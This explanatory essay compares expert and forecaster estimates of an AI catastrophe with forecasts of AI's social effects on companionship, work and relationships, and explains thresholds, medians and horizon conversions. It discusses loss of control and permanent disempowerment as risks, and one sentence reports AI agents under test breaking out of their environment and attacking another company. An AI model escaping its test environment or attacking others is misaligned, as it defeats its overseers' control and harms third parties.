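# The likelihood of an AI catastrophe compared with that of AI's second-order social effects

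## What exactly is being compared?

Public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) focuses on two concerns. The first is a disaster in which an AI system escapes human control, or people use one as a weapon, and a large share of humanity dies. The second is slower change in work, politics, friendship and knowledge as people and institutions adjust to machines that can write and converse. Forecasting organisations and survey teams have published numerical estimates for parts of both, so readers may be inclined to compare the numbers directly.

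Comparing the two likelihoods requires defining both outcomes first. A catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, so a forecaster can give it a probability once someone has said what counts as one. Some social change is close to certain, so its probability means little until someone has specified the amount of change, how to measure it, the deadline, and the baseline for comparison.

### First-order and second-order effects

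A technology's first-order effects come from using it, while its second-order effects come from what people and institutions then do differently. UnHerd (2018), an opinion site, illustrated the distinction with self-driving cars, borrowing from the consultant Phil Levin. Fewer road deaths and more comfortable rides are first-order effects. If easier travel changes where people want to live, and therefore property prices, those changes are second-order effects.

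The car shows how far second-order effects can reach. In 1900 a commuter who took the streetcar still had to walk from the stop, so homes and businesses crowded around the stations, and shops stood within walking distance of their customers. The car's first-order effect was to let people travel faster and at times they chose. Families could then live on cheap land far from any station, builders put up suburbs, and long commutes became normal. Retailers followed with large shops outside the towns. Benedict Evans points out in *Cars and second order consequences* that this kind of retail depends on cheap land and on customers who are willing to drive and park. Once the shops had moved, a household without a car was worse off than it had been before cars existed.

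Evans repeats a saying that it was easy to predict mass car ownership but hard to predict Wal-Mart. He illustrates this with his own guesses about electric cars. Well over half of US tobacco sales take place at petrol stations, often on impulse, so some people may smoke less if electric cars put those stations out of business. Tobacco kills about 500,000 Americans a year, compared with 35,000 killed in car crashes, so this side effect could matter more to public health than any change engineers make to the car itself. Evans isn't certain that smoking will fall, but he thinks electric cars will probably have some effect of this kind, and that people should look for it outside the car industry.

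When a pupil asks a chatbot to explain a historical event, the first-order effect is an explanation, right or wrong, within seconds. If most pupils do the same, teachers who can no longer tell who wrote an essay may stop setting essays as homework and assess pupils in class instead. Pupils may get less practice at drafting and more at checking. Employers may trust school marks less, and children may get used to asking a machine before they ask an adult. Each of these steps is somebody's response to the one before, and each could go differently. For example, a school might use the same chatbot as a tutor and end up with better writers.

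The boundary between first-order and second-order effects is blurry. Levin reasonably counts truck drivers losing their jobs as a first-order effect, because a machine does the work directly. The later effects on wages, on towns along the freight routes and on how people there vote are second-order, but employment statistics mix the two. An effect's order also doesn't determine its size or speed.

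### What counts as a catastrophe

Much of the recent forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the US public and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe as a disaster caused by AI that kills, within five years, more than one in ten of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that is over 800 million deaths.

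Extinction also had a threshold in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022. It meant a fall in the human population to 5,000 people or fewer, according to a blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than human extinction. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using it to mean either human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Ord also requires a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh disputes this condition because she thinks many smaller harms could build up to the same result.

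These definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity and was followed by full recovery would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems permanently held all power while eight billion people lived on in comfort, that would be an existential catastrophe on most readings of "potential", but it would not meet the 10% threshold. Someone who expects the second outcome can consistently assign a high probability to existential catastrophe and a low one to mass death.

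Informal estimates blur these distinctions. People in the field quote figures for "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI ends very badly. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online collection of such estimates, sorts them by the question each person had in mind. It identifies at least four: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether humans will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly in some looser sense. Where public figures fall in a ranking by p(doom) therefore depends partly on how they define it.

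The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh lists four senses, including the probability of an unwanted event and that probability multiplied by the size of the harm. In her example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, with an average liability of $500,000. The risk is 1% in the first sense and $5,000 per consultation in the second. Two people who disagree over whether catastrophe or social change is "the bigger risk" may be using the word in different senses.

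### Why a social effect has no single probability

AI companionship is a good test case because several organisations have tried to measure it and their results differ widely. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, but only 4% of all adults ever did so for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, Elon University, 2026) reported that 27% of internet-using US adults were "AI companion users", a category that covered uses from romantic chat to talking with a chatbot for amusement. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* found that 67% of an international sample used AI for emotional support at least monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*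 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked the LEAP panel to forecast a measure that combined several uses and counted only people who report daily use.

| What counts | Who | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companionship, ever | US adults | 4% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Emotional support or advice, ever | US adults | 10% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationship, daily | US adults | 6% | Murphy and colleagues (starting value for the forecast) |
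| Social, emotional and personal uses, including amusement | US adults online | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
| Emotional support, daily / weekly / monthly | International sample | 15% / 43% / 67% | Collective Intelligence Project |

Some of the spread comes from differences in who answered, but much of it comes from the choice of measure. In the last row's survey, the share reporting monthly use is more than four times the share reporting daily use.

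Even with the measure fixed, the probability that AI companions "become common" by 2030 depends on the threshold for "common". On the LEAP definition, the median expert forecast for 2030 was 15% of adults. If common means at least 1% of adults, the probability is nearly 1, since the share was already about 6%. If it means at least 15%, the median expert would put the probability at about 0.5. If it means at least 90%, the probability is close to 0.

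The likelihood also depends on the date. According to the summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), experts on the panel expected 10% by 2027 and 30% by 2040, so reaching the 15% threshold is less likely than not by 2027 and more likely than not by 2040.

The comparison world is harder to define. Counting the users of AI companions doesn't require one, because nobody had an AI companion before there was AI. But that count only measures adoption, and most people who worry about companions worry about what happens to human friendships. Suppose that friendships decline over the next ten years while companion use grows. Companions may have displaced friends, lonely people may have turned to companions, or phones and working hours may have driven both. Telling these explanations apart requires an estimate of how friendships would have changed without AI, and nobody can observe that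 world. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users to make the comparison for themselves, which users could do only by guessing what their relationships would be like without chatbots. Of those users, 72% said that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said that they help and 15% said that they hurt.

They also show that a social effect can be good or bad. A catastrophe is bad by definition, but a 50% chance that 15% of adults will use an AI companion daily doesn't tell us whether that would be a good thing. The same change may be good for a housebound widower and bad for a shy teenager. Larger effects can be mixed as well. The Forecasting Research Institute titled its survey on AI's benefits *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

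Estimates of catastrophe also depend on thresholds. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The five-year window also affects what counts as a catastrophe. The organisers of the 2022 tournament left climate change out of their catastrophe questions because its effects would arrive too slowly to qualify. Deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe may be difficult too, as some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

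Still, the catastrophe question has a clearer threshold. It lies so far outside ordinary experience that people would hardly dispute whether the world had crossed it, and forecasters have largely agreed on one version of it. There is no similar agreement on how many people would have to use AI companions daily before society counted as changed.

### How to read the forecasts

A forecasting question needs **resolution criteria**, the written rules for deciding whether the event has occurred. According to Murphy and colleagues, these criteria reduce differences in how forecasters interpret the question and make it possible to score the answers later. The criteria can exclude events that a casual reader would count. For example, LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed,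 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

Wording can also change what a number means. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning systems that match or surpass the best human minds and workers. But the question on the form was what percentage of LEAP panelists would pick that description at the end of 2030. An expert could therefore have answered 23% while being certain that another description would get more votes.

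A **conditional forecast** is a probability or quantity given on the assumption that something else has happened. LEAP uses them to compare a rapid-progress scenario with a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Each figure applies only if its scenario occurs. The gap between them is only partly an effect of AI progress, because forecasters also take into account other ways a world with rapid progress may differ.

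A forecast of a quantity is often most useful as an **exceedance probability**, the chance that a loss, a number of deaths, or a share of the population reaches at least a given level by a given date. For example, experts give a one-in-four chance that those cybercrime losses reach $93 billion or more in the rapid-progress world. Exceedance probabilities also help with the companion problem, which has no single answer, because they can be plotted as a curve with one probability for each threshold.

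A group's estimate also depends on how its answers are summarised. Suppose five forecasters give a catastrophe 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, while the mean is 13.3%, almost all of it due to one person. Answers about AI catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way, so a headline figure can differ more than tenfold depending on whether it is a median or a mean. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it also ignores how worried the most worried people are, which is a loss if they know something the others don't. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, but they use averages where respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because medians need not add up to 100%.

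Forecasts with different horizons need converting before anyone can compare them. The usual method assumes that the yearly rate of the event, h, stays constant. The chance of getting through n years without it is then e^(−hn), and this must equal 1 − p, where p is the probability over the whole period. Solving for the rate gives

h = −ln(1 − p)/n

A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 3% chance over 75 years puts the annual risk at 0.0305/75, or about 0.04%. Another who gives it a 1% chance over nine years puts the annual risk at about 0.11%, nearly three times as high, despite the smaller headline number. Plain division gives almost the same result for small probabilities but understates the annual risk for large ones. The 62% by 2050 above amounts to about 4% a year, where division would suggest 2.5%.

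Assuming a constant rate simplifies the conversion, but the assumption may well be false. The experts' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe under rapid progress, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, imply a yearly rate about half as high after 2050 as before. An estimate without a date can't be converted, which, as Globaia notes, rules out one of the best-known surveys of AI researchers.

The formula also doesn't directly apply to a social process. The share of adults with an AI companion has a level and a growth rate, but no yearly chance of "occurring". One could define an event, such as the share first passing 30%, but its chance in any year depends on how close the share already is, so a constant rate makes little sense.

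## How likely do experts and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is?

The most detailed recent estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI develops slowly and 10% if it develops rapidly. Figures from other surveys and public statements range from well under 1% to 70% or more, but most of them are answers to a different question.

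### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute planned to question them about once a month for three years. Not all of them answer every round. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts for the second round, in August and September 2025: 97 research staff at think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. The round also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Computer scientists and industry professionals made up only 43% of the experts, so many LEAP experts study AI's effects rather than build it.

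These experts disagree a lot. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. A median from the panel is therefore the midpoint of a wide range of opinion, and few members may hold exactly that view.

The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe under LEAP's slow scenario, with AI still only an assistant in 2030, and under its rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

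| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than twelve times the slow one. A likely reason is that if AI is still just an assistant in 2030, it will have had little opportunity to kill hundreds of millions of people.

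In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to count. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to adopt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A low forecast made on this basis depends on governments acting, so it isn't evidence that they don't need to act.

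The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives such a catastrophe a 15% chance by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of this total risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

The experts seem to expect rapid progress to raise the risk from AI but leave other risks about the same, which would explain that change. If AI accounts for 2 percentage points of risk in the slow world, and that is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. In the rapid world, the total is 15% and AI accounts for 10 points, which also leaves 5%. This calculation is only approximate, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up.

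These figures all assume a particular speed of progress. Secondhand reports of the wave also give unconditional medians of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for experts, and 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% by the same years for superforecasters. The institute's own summary of the wave doesn't include these medians, so they are less reliable than the conditional figures.

The expert figures are at least consistent with the conditional ones. A forecaster's overall probability should equal the average of her conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is. In 2025 the panel's average expert gave rapid progress 23%. If every other scenario carried only the slow world's risk, the overall risk by 2100 would be

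0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

The same calculation gives 1.9% by 2050 and 0.3% by 2030. These results are probably a little low, because LEAP also has a middle scenario whose risk presumably lies between the other two. The 23% is also only a rough weight, since it comes from experts' predictions of how the panel would vote in 2030.

The experts' views on timing help explain why their near-term figures are so small. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that most of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, before 2100, with a median date of 2050. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 has little reason to expect it to kill 800 million people by 2030.

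### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The general version of the question has no deadline.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The commentator Richard Hanania reports the same median, with about a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1% or less and about a quarter putting it at 25% or more. He concludes that there is no expert consensus for an outsider to defer to.

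The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, but the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer this kind of question with round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their minds. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and the median would have fallen below 10% if just over one in a hundred respondents had given a lower number.

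#### The effect of wording

AI Impacts randomly assigns each researcher one of three versions of its question. One is general, one adds a 100-year deadline, and one asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* medians of 5% for the general version, 5% for the 100-year version and 10% for the version about control.

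The result for control is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. Perhaps a specific route to disaster seems more likely because it is easier to imagine. According to the paper, as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the share of respondents who gave more than 10% varied from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the question.

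Wording seems to have mattered less in the 2024 round, at least for the mean. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, almost the same as for the general version alone.

Some critics object to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking researchers in the 2023 round for a probability of extinction lends weight to the idea that AI threatens human survival. The question may have that effect on the public, but it's harder to see how it could explain the researchers' answers, since they were free to write zero and some did.

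#### Who replied

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate the field's concern.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that selection bias can't explain the 5% median of the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of fear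 of AI.

This is a good reason to think that AI safety enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. It tells us less about the people who never replied, nine in ten of those invited in 2024. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. The answers also predate July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

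The result has also been misquoted. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI with current methods, describing the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The question the researchers answered also covered permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who gave 10% might have thought that human extinction was very unlikely and that disempowerment made up nearly all of the risk.

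### The 2022 tournament

Before it set up LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast well. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes each group as having its own claim to knowledge about the future, the experts through their subject expertise and the superforecasters through their record of accurate short-term predictions.

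The groups ended far apart, with a median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 of 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. These figures should be lower than LEAP's because they are for extinction, while LEAP's are for the death of a tenth of humanity. Like LEAP's, they depended heavily on timing. Hadshar reports that the estimated risk more than quadrupled on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070.

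The participants made these forecasts before ChatGPT's release, so the forecasts are now mainly useful as a record of what careful people thought at the time. The gap between experts and superforecasters has persisted. For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute chose participants because they disagreed. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, gives a median of 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics.

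The tournament's organisers also showed how much the format of a question can matter when probabilities are tiny. Members of the public put existential risk at a median of 5% when asked for a percentage, but at about 1 in 15 million when asked for odds and given examples of other rare events for comparison. People with no settled view take their sense of scale from the question.

### Individual opinions from September 2026

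In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

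Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His wording suggests that he was judging an existing figure, not one he had worked out himself, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports him as saying that there is a 10% chance.

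Other people in the field gave higher figures, or none at all. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) cites a statement by Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time horizon. It also mentions a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. As with the LEAP scenarios, that figure depends on a condition, so Williams could still think extinction is unlikely if he expects governments to step in.

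Irving's estimate comes from a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, a number he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that the interviewees are not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and safety team members are over-represented.

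These statements matter because the speakers know the technology well and some of them see it before the public does, but they are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.1% has no obvious reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* does include sceptics, such as Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Unlike many such claims, Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, but it would still be hard to refute. He gives extinction slightly more than a 10% chance and survival nearly 90%, so survival would be only weak evidence against him.

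### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the spread disappears once the estimates cover the same length of time. Take an overall risk of 5% by 2100, the unconditional figure attributed to LEAP's experts. About 74.5 years remained when the survey took place, so the constant-rate formula gives

−ln(0.95)/74.5 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07% a year

For a 10% chance within a decade, it gives

−ln(0.90)/10 ≈ 0.0105, or about 1% a year

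The two probabilities, 10% and 5%, differ by a factor of two, but the yearly rates differ by a factor of fifteen. The gap in opinion is even wider, because the 10% refers to everyone dying and the 5% to the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Extinction within five years would also meet LEAP's threshold, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance must give a catastrophe as LEAP defines it at least a 10% chance.

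The table below applies the same conversion to the main estimates.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate | Rate per year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) | 0.03% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) | Same | 2100 | 10% (median) | 0.14% | Forecasting Research Institute |
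| Superforecasters (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) | 0.005% | Hadshar |
| AI experts (2022) | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) | 0.04% | Hadshar |
| AI researchers (December 2024) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% (median) | No conversion possible | Portfolio |
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% | Over 1% | Los Angeles Times |
| Marcus Williams (2026, reported) | Extinction, without regulation or a slowdown | Three years | 70% | 40% | *Will AI kill us all* |

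Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article mistakenly says "this decade", which has only about four years left. A 10% risk over four years instead of ten more than doubles the yearly rate.

LEAP's experts and the researchers in the AI Impacts survey may disagree less than the headlines suggest. The researchers' 10% has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone being killed. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the next 100 years, the median was 5%, the same as the figure attributed to LEAP's experts for 2100. The match is partly luck, since the outcomes and dates differ, but the figures give no reason to think that AI researchers as a group are much more worried than LEAP's mixed panel. Both groups differ more from the safety staff who spoke out in September 2026 and from the superforecasters of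 2022 than they do from each other.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the choice of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using almost the same question as AI Impacts. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk and its version of the question added the word "unimpeded". AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

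This pattern may arise because people who are already worried are more likely to go into AI safety or attend talks about it, in which case their high estimates are weak evidence about the risk. But studying the problem could also make people more worried, and then their estimates would deserve extra weight. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate them.

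Estimates vary widely even among AI researchers. In 2023, the middle 90% of their answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Smaller surveys from autumn 2026 had similar results. In one, by the news site Cybernews, more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

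The various 10% estimates don't support one another, though the figure comes up so often that it can look like a consensus. The median of the AI Impacts survey is for extinction or disempowerment at any time. Hinton was probably reacting to Hubinger. NDTV reports another 10% from a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, in which more than 270 experts considered the chance of more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses in the next five years without additional safeguards. LEAP's threshold is much higher, at over 800 million deaths. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10.0%, with much less spread than among human researchers. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had already written.

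Some experts won't give a number. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said that far too little is known to make an estimate. A median of numerical answers leaves out this third group, so it makes a field look more willing to estimate the risk than it is.

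## How likely do they think large social changes from AI are?

Experts on the LEAP panel think AI will probably change society a great deal by 2040. On average, they give a 70% chance that its impact by then will at least match that of electricity. Most of the panel's other forecasts about society are either estimates of a change's size, such as a growth rate in 2050, or counts of the experts who expect a change, and neither directly measures how likely the change is.

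### The overall scale of the change

LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale to ask about AI's total impact. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The example for Level 10, a technology of the epoch, is the rise of humans.

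In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely AI was to be at each level by 2040. The experts' average answers were 35% for Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers (34%, 23% and 8.5%), while the public expected less. Added together, the experts' averages give a 35% chance of at least Level 9 and a 70% chance of at least Level 8. The remaining 30% covers outcomes in which AI matters about as much as the credit card, or less.

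The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Some individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

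The scale measures how much AI matters, for good or ill. If AI killed a tenth of humanity, it would presumably rank near the top, so part of the 11% for Level 10 may reflect forecasts of catastrophe. The scale also combines first-order and second-order effects. Electricity's rank reflects both electric light and motors and the factories, cities and habits that people built around them.

### Relationships and thinking

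In the same wave, panelists answered more specific questions about whether AI would make people in the US better or worse at solving problems, making difficult decisions, thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The table gives the share of each group that held a view.

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Experts | Superforecasters | US public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
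| AI's overall impact on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Among experts, 58.3% expect people to get better at making difficult decisions. Only 36.9% of the public agree, while 39% expect people to get worse. The public is more pessimistic than experts except about relationships, where the two groups are equally pessimistic.

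It would be easy to misread the 68.4% as the probability that AI will damage relationships. It is the share of experts who expect that result, and an expert who is 55% sure counts the same as one who is 95% sure. Suppose that people say they expect a change whenever they think it more likely than not. The experts' average probability could then be as low as 34%, if the 68.4% are barely convinced and everyone else is certain that they are wrong. It could also be as high as 84%, if the 68.4% are certain and everyone else is close to undecided:

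0.684 × 50% + 0.316 × 0% ≈ 34%

0.684 × 100% + 0.316 × 50% ≈ 84%

On the same assumption, the median expert must put the probability above 50%, because more than half of them expect the change. The share doesn't show how far above 50% the median is, or how much worse people would get. An expert who foresees slightly fewer close friendships gives the same answer as one who foresees mass loneliness.

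Other surveys have found a similar pattern. According to Stanford HAI, AI experts and the US public disagree about nearly everything in AI's future, but both expect it to harm elections and personal relationships. On jobs, 73% of experts are positive, compared with 23% of the public. Yet only 19% of experts expect AI to lead to more jobs over the next 20 years, while 39% expect fewer. Many of the optimists must therefore mean something other than the number of jobs, such as the quality of work. Among the public, 64% expect fewer jobs and 5% expect more. These figures are also shares of people, not probabilities that jobs will disappear.

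### Companions and work

The forecasts from LEAP's 2025 waves are mostly about adoption. The public expected 20% of US adults to use AI companions daily by 2040, while the experts expected 30%. The 27% reported by the Imagining the Digital Future Center isn't limited to daily use, so it can't be compared directly with these forecasts.

The median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The public forecast 10%. Stanford HAI gives the experts' forecast as 80%, which is almost certainly a mistake. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put a similar question to economists, who forecast 10.1% by 2030, or 24.2% if AI progress is rapid.

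Assisted hours measure how much people use AI at work, which may or may not lead to job losses. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued. That would leave about 4.5% fewer such jobs than the trend implies, a loss that is hard to notice because it consists of jobs that employers never create.

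### How likely is rapid progress?

Many of LEAP's forecasts about society assume either slow or rapid AI progress, so their importance depends on how likely each scenario is. LEAP's 23% for rapid progress by 2030 is a forecast of how the panel will later vote, so it doesn't give the probability of that scenario.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal traced how the institute's report turned this into a probability. The main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". Those two chances differ because a panel can be wrong.

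An example adapted from titotal shows how far apart the numbers can be. Imagine an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

LEAP scored the answers by squared error, which a forecaster minimises by giving the average, so her best answer was 36%. If LEAP had used absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the result she thinks more likely. Her answer could therefore be above or below 23%, depending on the scoring rule, without any change in her views about AI.

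Few people probably worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. titotal thinks many others probably did too. If so, the 23% combines answers to different questions that nobody can now separate.

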